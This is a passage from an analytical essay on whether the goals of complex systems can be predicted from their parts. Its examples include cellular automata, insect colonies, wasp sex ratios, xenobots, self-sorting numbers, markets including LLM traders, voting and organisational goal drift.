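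One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if the three cells centred on it are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. They divided the row into blocks of three cells and labelled a block 1 if it was 111 and 0 if it was anything else. Every three steps of rule 146, the labels change according to the much simpler rule 128, under which a block becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1.

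We can check this for the middle block of three. At each step, we lose one cell at either end, because we do not know what lies beyond it. If all nine cells start as 1, rule 146 gives:

111111111 → 1111111 → 11111 → 111

The three labels were 1, 1 and 1, so rule 128 correctly predicts a 1 for the middle block. If the first cell is 0 instead, we get:

011111111 → 0111111 → 01111 → 011

Rule 128 predicts a 0 from the labels 0, 1 and 1, which is correct because 011 counts as 0. The method works for every starting pattern because, under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier. The middle block can therefore be 111 after three steps only if all nine cells began as 1.

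The coarse rule lets us predict what happens to large structures without running rule 146. A solid stretch of nine blocks with 0-blocks on either side shrinks to seven, five, three and then one, and disappears after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of the original rule. But we lose the fine pattern. If the nine cells start as 101111111, the labels are again 0, 1 and 1, but the middle block becomes 001 instead of 011. A small change like this can spread through the fine pattern without limit and never change any label that the coarse rule predicts.

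Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that researchers have proved irreducible, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse rule for it as well. Under Rule 110, the sequence 01010 can occur only in the starting pattern. If we label blocks of five cells 1 when they read 01010 and 0 otherwise, every label is 0 from the first coarse step onwards, so the prediction is always correct but gives almost no information.

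Israeli and Goldenfeld later looked for better cases in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They examined a universal automaton whose cells can take 14 values. Its inventors had left part of its rule open, so Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by letting cells keep their values in the unspecified situations. They could then group the cells so that three kinds of lasting structure stay in place. This is a real prediction about an irreducible system, but only that certain things will not move. They also coarse-grained rule 184, a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, by counting the cars in each pair of cells. The coarse version shows stretches of empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

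Israeli and Goldenfeld explain their success by the small amount of information in the original rule. A table that gives the new state of a three-cell block for every state of the block and its neighbours has 2⁹ = 512 entries, but all of them follow from the eight entries of the cell rule. The larger table therefore contains many regularities that can be captured in a coarse rule. In tests on thousands of random rules, the chance of finding a coarse version approached certainty as the blocks grew, but this evidence is only numerical because they could not prove the connection. Many of the coarse versions are as trivial as the one for rule 110, so 240 out of 256 overstates how often coarse-graining yields a useful forecast. The two physicists suspect that they failed to coarse-grain the other 16 rules only because they lacked the computing power.

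### Knowing which description will matter

Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for labels that worked. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that in evolution such a search could not begin, because organisms acquire new functions that nobody could have listed beforehand. Palessandro (2026) examines this claim mathematically in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*. The paper shows that even when it is easy to list every large-scale quantity that might matter, the problem of telling which of them will matter can be unsolvable.

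The proof uses an invented system with one visible bit, which the forecaster wants to predict, and an endless row of hidden bits. At some steps, the system copies a hidden bit into the visible one, and the forecaster then needs to know that hidden bit. In one version, the system copies the hidden bits in order, so the forecaster knows when each will matter. In the other, the system runs all possible programs side by side, a step at a time, and copies hidden bit *n* only when program *n* stops. Determining whether that bit will ever matter then means determining whether the program will ever stop, which is undecidable.

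Palessandro also proves that both problems are solvable for a finite system with known rules, although the search may be infeasible in practice. Even three cells, with eight possible states, allow 4,140 ways of grouping those states. The undecidable version is highly artificial, and there is no evidence that colonies or neural networks resemble it. Still, it shows that anyone who watches for long enough will see a hidden bit come to matter if it ever does, but no amount of watching can establish that it never will. Similarly, tests can reveal an unwanted goal in an AI system but cannot rule one out in situations they do not cover.

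### Is a goal a coarse property?

A forecaster can predict that an ant colony will restore its foraging after losing workers without predicting which ants will go out or what paths they will take. If a system reaches the same outcome from many starting points, the forecaster does not need to know exactly where it started. Goals should therefore be easier to predict than exact behaviour, and a system whose exact behaviour is irreducible may still have a predictable goal.

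Bedau describes such a case in a computer model by Norman Packard, in which simulated creatures search for food, reproduce and mutate. When the researchers set the mutation rate themselves, populations did best near the lower edge of a band between roughly 0.001 and 0.01. They therefore expected that if each creature carried a gene for its own mutation rate, natural selection would bring the rates down to about this band, and it did. When they scrambled the genes that controlled the creatures' behaviour, mutation rates rose sharply and later returned to their earlier level. Bedau regards this process as weakly emergent, yet the researchers used the selection pressure and simpler runs of the same model to predict correctly where the mutation rates would settle, without deriving the result from the rules that each creature follows.

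A coarse property can still be unpredictable. Magnetisation is an average over an entire grid, yet Gu and colleagues made it undecidable by adding blocks that amplify the state of one cell into a large-scale difference. A forecaster can safely ignore details only if the system does not amplify them.

Small differences can have little effect on a system at one stage and a large effect at another. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system with two attractors, where a coarse description can record which attractor the system circles and leave out its exact path. But if the system starts near the boundary between the two basins, a tiny difference in its starting point can decide which attractor it reaches. Training a neural network could work similarly. The finished network might pursue its goal steadily despite disturbances, although slightly different random starting weights would have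 given it another goal. Developers could then discover the goal by testing the finished network, but could not have predicted it from a coarse description of the training.

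## How well have biologists predicted what colonies, cells and organisms will pursue?

Biologists can remove ants from a trail or add robots to a group of cockroaches, so they can test forecasts of collective behaviour that would be hard to test in a human society. Some have measured how individual animals behave and calculated how a group should behave. Others have ignored the rules individuals follow and worked out which outcome natural selection should favour.

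### Bees choosing a nest

In spring, several thousand honeybees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a good hollow returns and performs a waggle dance, which leads other scouts to inspect the hollow. No bee directs the choice, but the swarm must settle on one site because it has only one queen.

Thomas Seeley and colleagues (2012) took two honeybee swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest holes and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts with pink or yellow paint according to the box they visited. While the swarms were deciding, scouts often butted a bee that was dancing to advertise a box and gave a short buzz. This "stop signal" makes the dancer more likely to quit dancing. Of 237 stop signals, 213 came from scouts that had visited the other box.

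The researchers then wrote equations for the number of scouts supporting each box, based on what they had seen individual bees do. In the model, two equal boxes produced a permanent tie if scouts signalled to all dancers alike, or if they signalled only to their rivals but did so too rarely. Above a critical rate of signalling to rivals, the swarm settled on one of the equal boxes at random, and if one box was clearly better, the swarm chose it.

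Seeley and colleagues already knew that swarms reach decisions, so the equations explain the outcome but did not predict it. They also show that the outcome can depend on which bees receive the stop signals. A biologist who had recorded the signals but not who received them would have predicted deadlock. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* reports that bees' responses to these signals also vary with the size of the colony, so a rule measured in one colony may be wrong for a larger one.

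### Ants leaving the nest

Prabhakar and colleagues tested their model of harvester ants in 62 field trials. For about three minutes of each trial, they stopped returning foragers from reaching the nest, and they filmed how the flow of outgoing ants fell and recovered. The model updates the rate at which ants leave at every short time step:

new rate = old rate + *c* × (ants that returned) − *q* × (ants that left)

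Each returning ant raises the rate by *c*, and each departure lowers it by *q* because fewer ants are then waiting at the entrance. The rate never falls below a small minimum.

The researchers fixed *q* and gave the model the real record of returning ants, so it had to reproduce only half of the cycle. They also fitted *c* separately to each trial on which they tested the model. In a stricter check, they averaged *c* over two of a colony's trials and used that average for the colony's other trials from the same year. This changed the error by about 16 percent on average, while randomness in the simulation alone changed it by 3 to 13 percent. A colony's responsiveness on one day is therefore a fair guide to its responsiveness on another, although the researchers left out some trials in which foraging was much slower.

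The simulated colonies followed the returning ants more closely than real colonies do, probably because the model leaves out factors like the shape of the nest. Even a good fit would not prove that the ants follow the model's rule. For example, *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency* (Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues, 2023) re-examined colonies whose foragers go out less often as the colony fills with food. An earlier analysis implied that each forager responds to how much food she is carrying and how fast that amount is changing, but the 2023 paper suggests that a simple rule for moving around the nest could produce the same pattern.

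### Cockroaches and robots

The best prediction from components comes from *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (Halloy, Sempo and colleagues, 2007). The researchers put 16 cockroaches in a round arena a metre across, with two shelters, one darker than the other. They also measured how often individuals enter and leave shelters. A cockroach alone under the lighter shelter left after about 15 seconds on average, but one with five companions stayed for more than five minutes. Cockroaches left the darker shelter only about a quarter less often than the lighter one. Company amplifies this slight preference, because cockroaches that enter a shelter stay longer if a few others have already settled there.

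The researchers then replaced four of the cockroaches with small robots wrapped in paper that smelled of cockroach. The robots followed the same kind of rule as the animals, but preferred the light shelter. In simulations using the measured rates, mixed groups chose the light shelter in 60 percent of the runs that ended in a clear choice. Real mixed groups chose it 61 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for groups of cockroaches alone.

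The match is partly luck, because only 22 of the 30 trials with mixed groups ended in a clear choice, and chance could easily have moved the 61 percent by ten points. The model did worse for cockroaches without robots, which chose the dark shelter 73 percent of the time instead of the predicted 89 percent. It also overestimated how often they would agree on one of two identical dark shelters. Halloy and colleagues attribute part of that error to the animals' stress during the first half hour, an explanation they added afterwards.

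Even so, they had set the rates from the movements of individuals rather than from the groups' choices, and the robots created a situation that cockroaches do not encounter in nature. More tests like this would be valuable, but *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research* describes joint swarm studies by biologists and roboticists as rare.

### How many sons a wasp should have

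Biologists can use natural selection to predict what an animal will do even when nobody knows how the animal works. In some wasps, the young mate where they hatch, and the females then leave to lay eggs elsewhere. If one mother lays all the eggs in a place, her sons compete only with one another for their own sisters, so she gains nothing from having more sons than she needs to fertilise her daughters. If several mothers lay in the same place, her sons can also mate with other mothers' daughters, so extra sons become worthwhile.

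In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton calculated the "unbeatable" proportion of sons, which no mother can improve on if the others use it too. For *n* unrelated mothers, it is:

proportion of sons = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*

Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each. The formula gives one quarter sons, so each mother has 25 sons and 75 daughters. The patch then holds 150 daughters and 50 sons, and each son mates three times on average. A mother's 75 daughters and her sons' 75 matings give her a total of 150. If she alone switched to 50 sons, the patch would hold 125 daughters and 75 sons, each son would average 1.67 matings, and her total would fall to 133. If she alone switched to 10 sons, her total would fall to 137.

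The formula needs a correction for wasp genetics. A fertilised wasp egg becomes a daughter and an unfertilised egg becomes a son, so a son has no father. Without inbreeding, this gives mothers no reason to favour either sex. But when brothers and sisters mate, mothers become more closely related to their daughters, while their relatedness to their sons doesn't change, as *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains. Selection then favours slightly more daughters, and the formula becomes (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / *n*(4*n* − 1). Hamilton at first miscalculated the effect of wasp genetics on relatedness and pointed out the mistake in 1971, according to *The rarer-sex effect*, a history of the theory.

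| Mothers sharing the patch | Sons, original formula | Sons, with wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

A prediction of zero sons means the smallest number that can fertilise all the daughters, according to *Inbreeding and selection on sex ratio in the bark beetle Xylosandrus germanus*. In *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, a lone mother's brood is usually around 10 to 15 percent male, and the proportion rises as more mothers share a host. Organisms as different as malaria parasites and fig wasps adjust their sex ratios in this way, according to *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* describes research on sex ratios as some of the best evidence that natural selection can produce precise adaptations. The fig wasp review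 also says that many studies support the theory, but that some of the examples are unconvincing.

The theory has limits. *Nasonia* mothers that run short of sperm produce too many sons, because they cannot fertilise enough eggs (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, 2022). In 1987 Allen Herre compared fig wasp species in Panama and found that each species' sex ratios came closest to the theory's predictions at the numbers of mothers it commonly encountered. The theory is less reliable in rare situations because selection has had little chance to adjust behaviour to them.

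The formula also doesn't describe the mechanism, which may be crude. Some fig wasps lay most of their sons first. When several mothers crowd into a fig, each lays fewer eggs, so sons make up a larger share of every brood without any mother having to count her rivals. But if an experimenter interrupted a lone mother early, sons would presumably make up a larger share of her brood than the very small one the formula predicts.

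### Conflicts between queens, workers and genes

Hamilton assumed that each mother controls her own brood. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* models what happens when some mothers kill other mothers' sons or control how many sons those mothers produce. In ant colonies, the queen lays the eggs but the workers raise them, and in 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare pointed out that selection on queens favours a different sex ratio from selection on workers.

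Ants have the same genetic system as wasps. If a queen has mated only once, her daughters share three-quarters of their genes with one another but only a quarter with their brothers. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so selection on queens favours giving the same amount of food to males as to young queens. Selection on workers favours giving three times as much to young queens. At that ratio, males are so scarce that the same amount of food produces three times as many matings when given to males as when given to young queens, which exactly offsets the workers being only a third as closely related to the males.

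Trivers and Hare weighed young queens and males from about 20 ant species and found that investment in females relative to males was closer to three to one than to equal, as expected if workers control the ratio. In slave-making ants, where captured workers of another species raise the brood but have no genetic stake in it, the ratio was close to equal. Critics replied that queens of many species mate more than once, and that competition between brothers could also explain the extra females. Liselotte Sundström's 1994 study of a wood ant provided a better test because it compared colonies of the same species. Colonies whose queen had mated once raised mostly females, while those whose queen had mated several times raised mostly males. The theory predicts this difference if workers control the ratio, because workers with different fathers are less closely related.

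To predict the colony's sex ratio, a forecaster therefore needed to know both the selection pressure and who controls the brood, which is a fact about the colony's parts.

Similar conflicts occur inside a single organism, because some genes spread in ways that harm the rest of the genome. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* discusses when biologists can usefully treat such genes as agents. Some male *Nasonia* wasps carry an extra chromosome called PSR (for "paternal sex ratio"). When sperm with this chromosome fertilises an egg, PSR causes the loss of the father's other chromosomes, and the egg develops into a son instead of a daughter. PSR still spreads, because it is passed on more reliably through sperm than through eggs. In many insects, bacteria that only mothers can pass on favour daughters instead, by killing male embryos. Anyone who knows how such an element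 is inherited can predict which sex it will favour, but Hamilton's formula does not predict that the element exists.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines when biologists can treat something that evolved as an agent with a goal. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha requires "unity of purpose", meaning that a thing's traits must serve one overall goal, usually the organism's fitness. Organisms meet this condition more readily than genes or groups. *How many ways can you die* reports that Okasha accepts that even organisms sometimes fail to meet it, because some traits evolve by chance or benefit particular genes. By this standard, an ant colony can have a single goal when finding food, which benefits queen and workers alike, but lack one when choosing a sex ratio.

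*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) proposes a simpler test of whether something could have survival and reproduction as goals. The test is whether it would survive and multiply if moved to a random place in its normal surroundings. Most organisms would, and so would many insect colonies, as beekeepers show when they move a hive. Some stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome would also pass, though a single human gene would not. This is a useful first check, but an ant colony can pass it while its queen and workers are in conflict over the brood.

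### Frog cells that gather other cells

Natural selection offers little help in predicting the goals of living things that have no evolutionary history of their own. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) removed stem cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and kept them in salt water. About 3,000 cells stuck together in a ball and grew moving hairs on its surface, which let it swim. Such clusters are widely known as xenobots.

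The researchers then put 12 of the balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimming balls. No new balls formed in dishes that contained only loose cells. When the researchers moved the offspring to a dish with fresh cells, the process could repeat, but the offspring shrank with each generation. The process stopped after one generation in four trials and after two in the fifth.

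No other known plant or animal reproduces like this, and natural selection had never favoured it in frogs. But the result was not a complete surprise, because earlier experiments had shown that such clusters sweep artificial particles into heaps, and the researchers replaced the particles with living cells. They also made a successful forecast using a computer program that tested many body shapes in a simplified simulation of the dish. The program favoured a C shape, and real C-shaped clusters kept reproducing for three generations on average and four at most. This forecast depended on having seen the balls reproduce, since the program searched for shapes that would prolong the process.

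It is doubtful that the clusters have reproduction as a goal. They gather cells as a by-product of swimming, and the experiments do not show that they would change course to make a pile more likely to form. But the case shows how little biologists can predict about what cells will do in new circumstances. Michael Levin, one of the researchers, made the same point, as Brown reports in *Xenobots*. After the frog work, nobody knew whether the clusters' abilities depended on the cells being embryonic or amphibian. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* showed that cells from adult human windpipes can also assemble themselves into moving clusters.

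### Numbers that sort themselves

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) studied a system with no hidden parts, because critics could attribute the surprising behaviour of xenobots to undiscovered machinery inside the cells. The researchers put 100 numbers in random order and let each number move itself. Under the "bubble" rule, a number swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under the "insertion" rule, it moves only to the left, and only once the numbers there are in order. Under the "selection" rule, it swaps directly into a target position unless a smaller number is already there, in which case the target shifts to the right.

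The researchers then mixed two rules in one row. The row still became sorted, but along the way, numbers that followed the same rule tended to gather, although no number could detect another's rule. With bubble and selection, the share of numbers next to one of their own kind rose from 50 percent to a peak of 72 percent and then fell back to 50. In a control experiment, where the two groups had different labels but followed the same rule, the peak was 65 percent. For selection and insertion, the peak was 69 percent, compared with 57 percent in the control, and for bubble and insertion, it was 65 percent, compared with 61 percent.

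Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this clustering was predictable, although they write that nobody could have predicted it. The selection rule sorts a row in about 1,100 swaps, while each of the others needs about 2,500. Numbers that follow the faster rule should reach the right part of the row first and stay next to each other until the slower ones arrive. This explains why bubble and insertion, which are almost equally fast, clustered least. In another experiment, each value appeared ten times, so clusters could remain in a sorted row. They lasted to the end in both mixtures that included the selection rule, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion. The researchers accept that the difference in speed can explain the clustering. Anyone who had measured each rule's speed separately could therefore have predicted which mixtures would cluster.

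Another objection is that the clustering is a goal only in the observer's description. The researchers define a goal as a target state that a system can reach despite obstacles, but they did not break up the clusters to see whether they would form again. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether statements about biological goals describe objective facts, reflect a human habit of seeing purposes, or are useful even if not literally true. Saying that the numbers seek their own kind is not very useful here, because it does not explain why one mixture clusters more than another, as the difference in speed does. Bourrat and Barron complain more generally that Levin's work often leaves it unclear whether a system really has goals or only behaves as if it did.

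There is better evidence for sorting itself as a goal, although the programmers intended that goal. When the researchers prevented some numbers from starting any moves, rows that followed the bubble rule still ended up almost in order, with an average of no errors for one such number and 2.6 for three. These rows also moved away from the correct order more often along the way, which the researchers call delayed gratification.

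### Which forecasts were most successful

Biologists made their most impressive forecasts by reasoning from selection pressure. Hamilton's formula makes a numerical prediction, and the predicted pattern holds in unrelated species with very different bodies and habits. This approach works best in circumstances that the animals' ancestors often faced and when we know who controls the outcome, and it could not have predicted the xenobots' behaviour.

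Biologists predicted a system's behavior from its parts most successfully when they could measure the individual parts and already knew the possible outcomes. Halloy and colleagues used cockroaches' movements to predict how often a mixed group of cockroaches and robots would choose each of two shelters, a case where they could not rely on natural selection as a guide. But they did not discover what the group would pursue by studying its members alone, because they already knew that cockroaches gather in shelters. Similarly, Seeley and colleagues already knew that swarms choose a nest, and Prabhakar and colleagues already knew that colonies adjust their foraging to the food supply.

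Even when biologists correctly predict a behaviour from natural selection, they may have identified its benefit rather than what the animal pursues. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. They probably benefit from something that accompanies that light level, such as safety from predators. A biologist reasoning from selection would predict that the plankton avoid predators, which would usually be right in a lake. In a tank with a lamp and a fish, the plankton would presumably still seek their usual light level, even if it led them to the fish.

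## How well have economists predicted what markets and organisations will pursue?

In economic theory, a competitive market moves towards equilibrium, a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly as much of each good as others want to sell. No buyer or seller needs to aim for this, so equilibrium is an emergent goal, like a colony's rate of foraging. Economists have tried to derive it from the assumption that everyone in the market behaves rationally, but have found that this assumption alone implies very little.

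### What rational consumers imply about a market

The excess demand for a good is the amount people want at current prices minus the amount available. If a shortage pushes the price up, and the higher price reduces the shortage, the market will settle where excess demand is zero.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu asked what economists can conclude about excess demand if they know only that all consumers have consistent preferences and buy what they like best among the things they can afford. In this setting, people own goods and pay for their purchases by selling some of them. Three properties carry over from the individuals to the market:

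- Continuity: a tiny change in prices causes only a tiny change in excess demand.
- Dependence on relative prices only: if every price doubles, nothing changes, because people's own goods also sell for twice as much.
- Walras's law: the total value of excess demand across all goods is zero. If apples cost £2 and loaves cost £1, and people want 10 more apples than exist, they must be offering 20 more loaves than anyone wants.

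Three properties of individual consumers' excess demand (demand minus supply) carry over to the whole market: it changes continuously with prices, it stays the same if all prices are multiplied by the same positive number, and its total value is zero. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that no other properties have to carry over. As long as no price is close to zero, any pattern of excess demand with these three properties could come from a population of rational consumers, and the population needs only as many consumers as there are goods.

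Rationality can disappear in this way because a change in price also changes people's incomes. Suppose a farmer has 100 loaves, wants £60 worth of tools, and eats any bread left over. The farmer sells 60 loaves at £1 each, but only 30 at £2. If buyers want 60 loaves at £1 and 40 at £2, raising the price from £1 to £2 creates a shortage, which pushes the price up further, even though everyone is behaving sensibly. With the right mixture of such people, a market can have several equilibria, or prices that never settle. Mantel showed in 1976 that the theorem still holds if each consumer would buy twice as much of everything on twice the income. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that it holds even if all consumers have identical preferences and fixed, unequal shares of total income.

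The theorem limits forecasters who know only that consumers are rational. Someone who also knew each person's preferences and possessions could add up their demands and look for the equilibria. The obstacle is missing information, a less fundamental limit than undecidability.

Werner Hildenbrand responded by looking for regularities in the population instead of the individual. In *Market Demand* (1994), he used British and French household surveys to show that spending patterns vary more among richer households than poorer ones. Under some further assumptions, this implies that total demand for a good falls when its price rises. But he took people's incomes as given, while the theorem's strangest results come from incomes that change with prices.

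Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin (1996) showed that rationality has testable consequences if economists can observe individual incomes. Suppose a town has 6 loaves and 20 apples on Monday, when a loaf costs £1 and an apple £2. On Tuesday it has 20 loaves and 6 apples, and the two prices are reversed. Ann spends £20 each day. On Monday she can get at most 6 loaves, so she must buy at least 7 apples, and her basket would cost at most £19 at Tuesday's prices. Similarly, her Tuesday basket would have cost at most £19 on Monday. So on each day she could have bought the other day's basket for less but chose not to, which means her preferences are inconsistent. If we didn't know Ann's income, we could explain the same prices by supposing that apple lovers had most of the money on Monday and bread lovers had most of it on Tuesday.

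The economist S. Abu Turab Rizvi objected that this reply requires data about individuals, whereas the theory was supposed to explain markets from aggregate data. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but a forecaster can collect the individual data.

### Traders who bid at random

Experiments suggest that a market's rules can matter more than its members' reasoning. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle. Prices were volatile, and the traders missed much of the possible gain. Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments instead used a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid matches an asking price. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* reports that prices in Smith's experiments quickly approached equilibrium.

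In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a double auction with programs that submitted random prices. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Each market had 12 traders. Every buyer had a private value for each unit of the good, and every seller had a private cost. "Unconstrained" programs picked any whole number from 1 to 200. "Constrained" programs picked at random from the prices at which they would not lose money. Neither kind learned or planned. Gode and Sunder compared both kinds with business students under five different sets of supply and demand conditions.

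They measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages:

| Market | Random, unconstrained | Random, constrained | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

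The constrained programs beat the students in three of the five markets. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction is efficient mainly because of its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example that shows why the market's structure matters. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Matching the three keenest buyers with the three cheapest sellers produces the largest possible gain, (10 − 1) + (8 − 3) + (6 − 5) = 15. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses money and the total gain is only 5. The auction makes the second outcome unlikely because the highest bid and the lowest asking price take priority. Even when traders choose their prices at random,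 a buyer who can go up to 10 will usually outbid one who must stop at 4.

Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer has a value of 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50, but random sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for more, so the average price must be higher. Cliff and Bruten could calculate the size of such gaps in advance from the probabilities, which makes this a successful prediction from components. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder had happened to choose arrangements in which the expected price was close to equilibrium. With human traders, the price also settled somewhat above the predicted level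 when Smith gave all sellers the same cost.

Gjerstad and Shachat make two further objections. First, the random traders' prices drift towards equilibrium within each trading day as the keenest traders leave, but they scatter again the next day. In typical runs, these prices varied about five times as much as prices among human traders. Second, Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes, but no market organiser could enforce it, because none knows what a good is worth to each buyer. The ban instead describes how the traders behave, since they refuse loss-making deals.

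This second objection seems right, and it weakens the claim that the rules alone made the auction efficient. The same auction achieved only 49 percent efficiency in one market when traders would accept losses. But *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* confirms that the rules also matter. In the original design, traders could draw new random prices after each trade. Without these new draws, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the auction efficient.

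More sophisticated traders can do worse. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran a double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all language models told to maximise their profit. Over five rounds, average efficiency ranged from 36 to 67 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 58 to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, rising from 79 to 91 percent. The GPT-5.4 traders kept improving their offers by a single cent, and many rounds ended before they had agreed on a price. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades. They also warn economists not to take high prices among AI traders as a sign of tacit collusion, because these markets may not reach the competitive price even without it. A forecaster who relied on the auction's record with people and random programs would have overestimated how efficient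 these markets would be.

### Groups that cannot rank their options

Organisations often make decisions by voting, which can leave a group without a consistent ranking of its options even when every member has one. Suppose a board has three members and must choose between projects A, B and C. From best to worst, the first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the board then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

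The board's decision then depends on the order of voting. If it first chooses between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The board adopts whichever project it left out of the first vote. Someone who knows every member's preferences therefore can't forecast the decision without also knowing the voting order. Knowing both is enough to forecast it exactly, provided the members vote honestly.

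Such cycles can be rare. If three voters each rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as from a small budget to a large one, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative, so the outcome follows from the voters' preferences alone.

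The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents with judgements of their own. Their argument starts from a problem about voting on connected questions. Imagine that a committee will launch a product only if it is both safe and affordable:

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
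| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat members equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always give consistent answers. A committee that wants to act consistently must therefore sometimes overrule its majority. This committee could vote only on safety and cost and let those answers decide, but it would then launch a product that two of its three members oppose launching.

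List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a question is not a simple function of its members' judgements on that question. This claim is weaker than strong emergence, because the members' judgements on all the questions, together with the procedure, still determine what the group decides. A pollster who asked the members only about the launch would make the wrong forecast, but could correct it by also asking about safety and cost and learning the procedure.

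### How organisations drift from their aims

Organisations can also change what they pursue over many years. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels examined why a few leaders controlled European socialist parties, which demanded democracy for everyone. He argued that a large party needs full-time officials, who acquire skills and information that ordinary members lack. Because these officials depend on the party for their living, they avoid risks that might destroy it, and the party's aim gradually shifts from revolution to its own survival. Michels called the rise of such leaders an "iron law", but there are exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for office for decades.

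In 1940, Robert Merton described a different route, which he called the displacement of goals. Bureaucracies reward officials for following rules, and officials come to value the rules for their own sake. In one example, officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew for an American expedition to Antarctica, because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence in the United States that he needed.

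Michels and Merton mainly explained drift that had already happened. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that predicts its direction. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them:

worker's benefit = salary + (bonus × measured effort) − cost of total effort

Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. On a fixed salary, the teacher will agree to spend 20 hours preparing pupils for tests and 20 hours teaching them to think. If the value of the education is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, it is 20 × 20 = 400. The school then introduces a bonus for test scores. Each hour moved to test preparation now earns the teacher more money for the same effort, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on it, and the value falls to 40 × 0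 = 0. Even if the bonus persuades the teacher to work 50 hours, it is still zero.

The model predicts that effort will move from unmeasured to measured work, especially when the two compete for the same hours. It also implies that employers should offer weak bonuses, or none, when important parts of a job are hard to measure. This helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages, although economists already knew that they did.

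But the model starts with a list of tasks, so it can't predict behaviour the forecaster hasn't thought of. The American company Lincoln Electric once paid typists for each keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to sell more products, opened accounts for customers without telling them. As with the rat farms of Hanoi, a forecaster could have predicted from the incentives that the numbers would rise, but it would have been harder to predict how people would raise them.

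### Proxy failure

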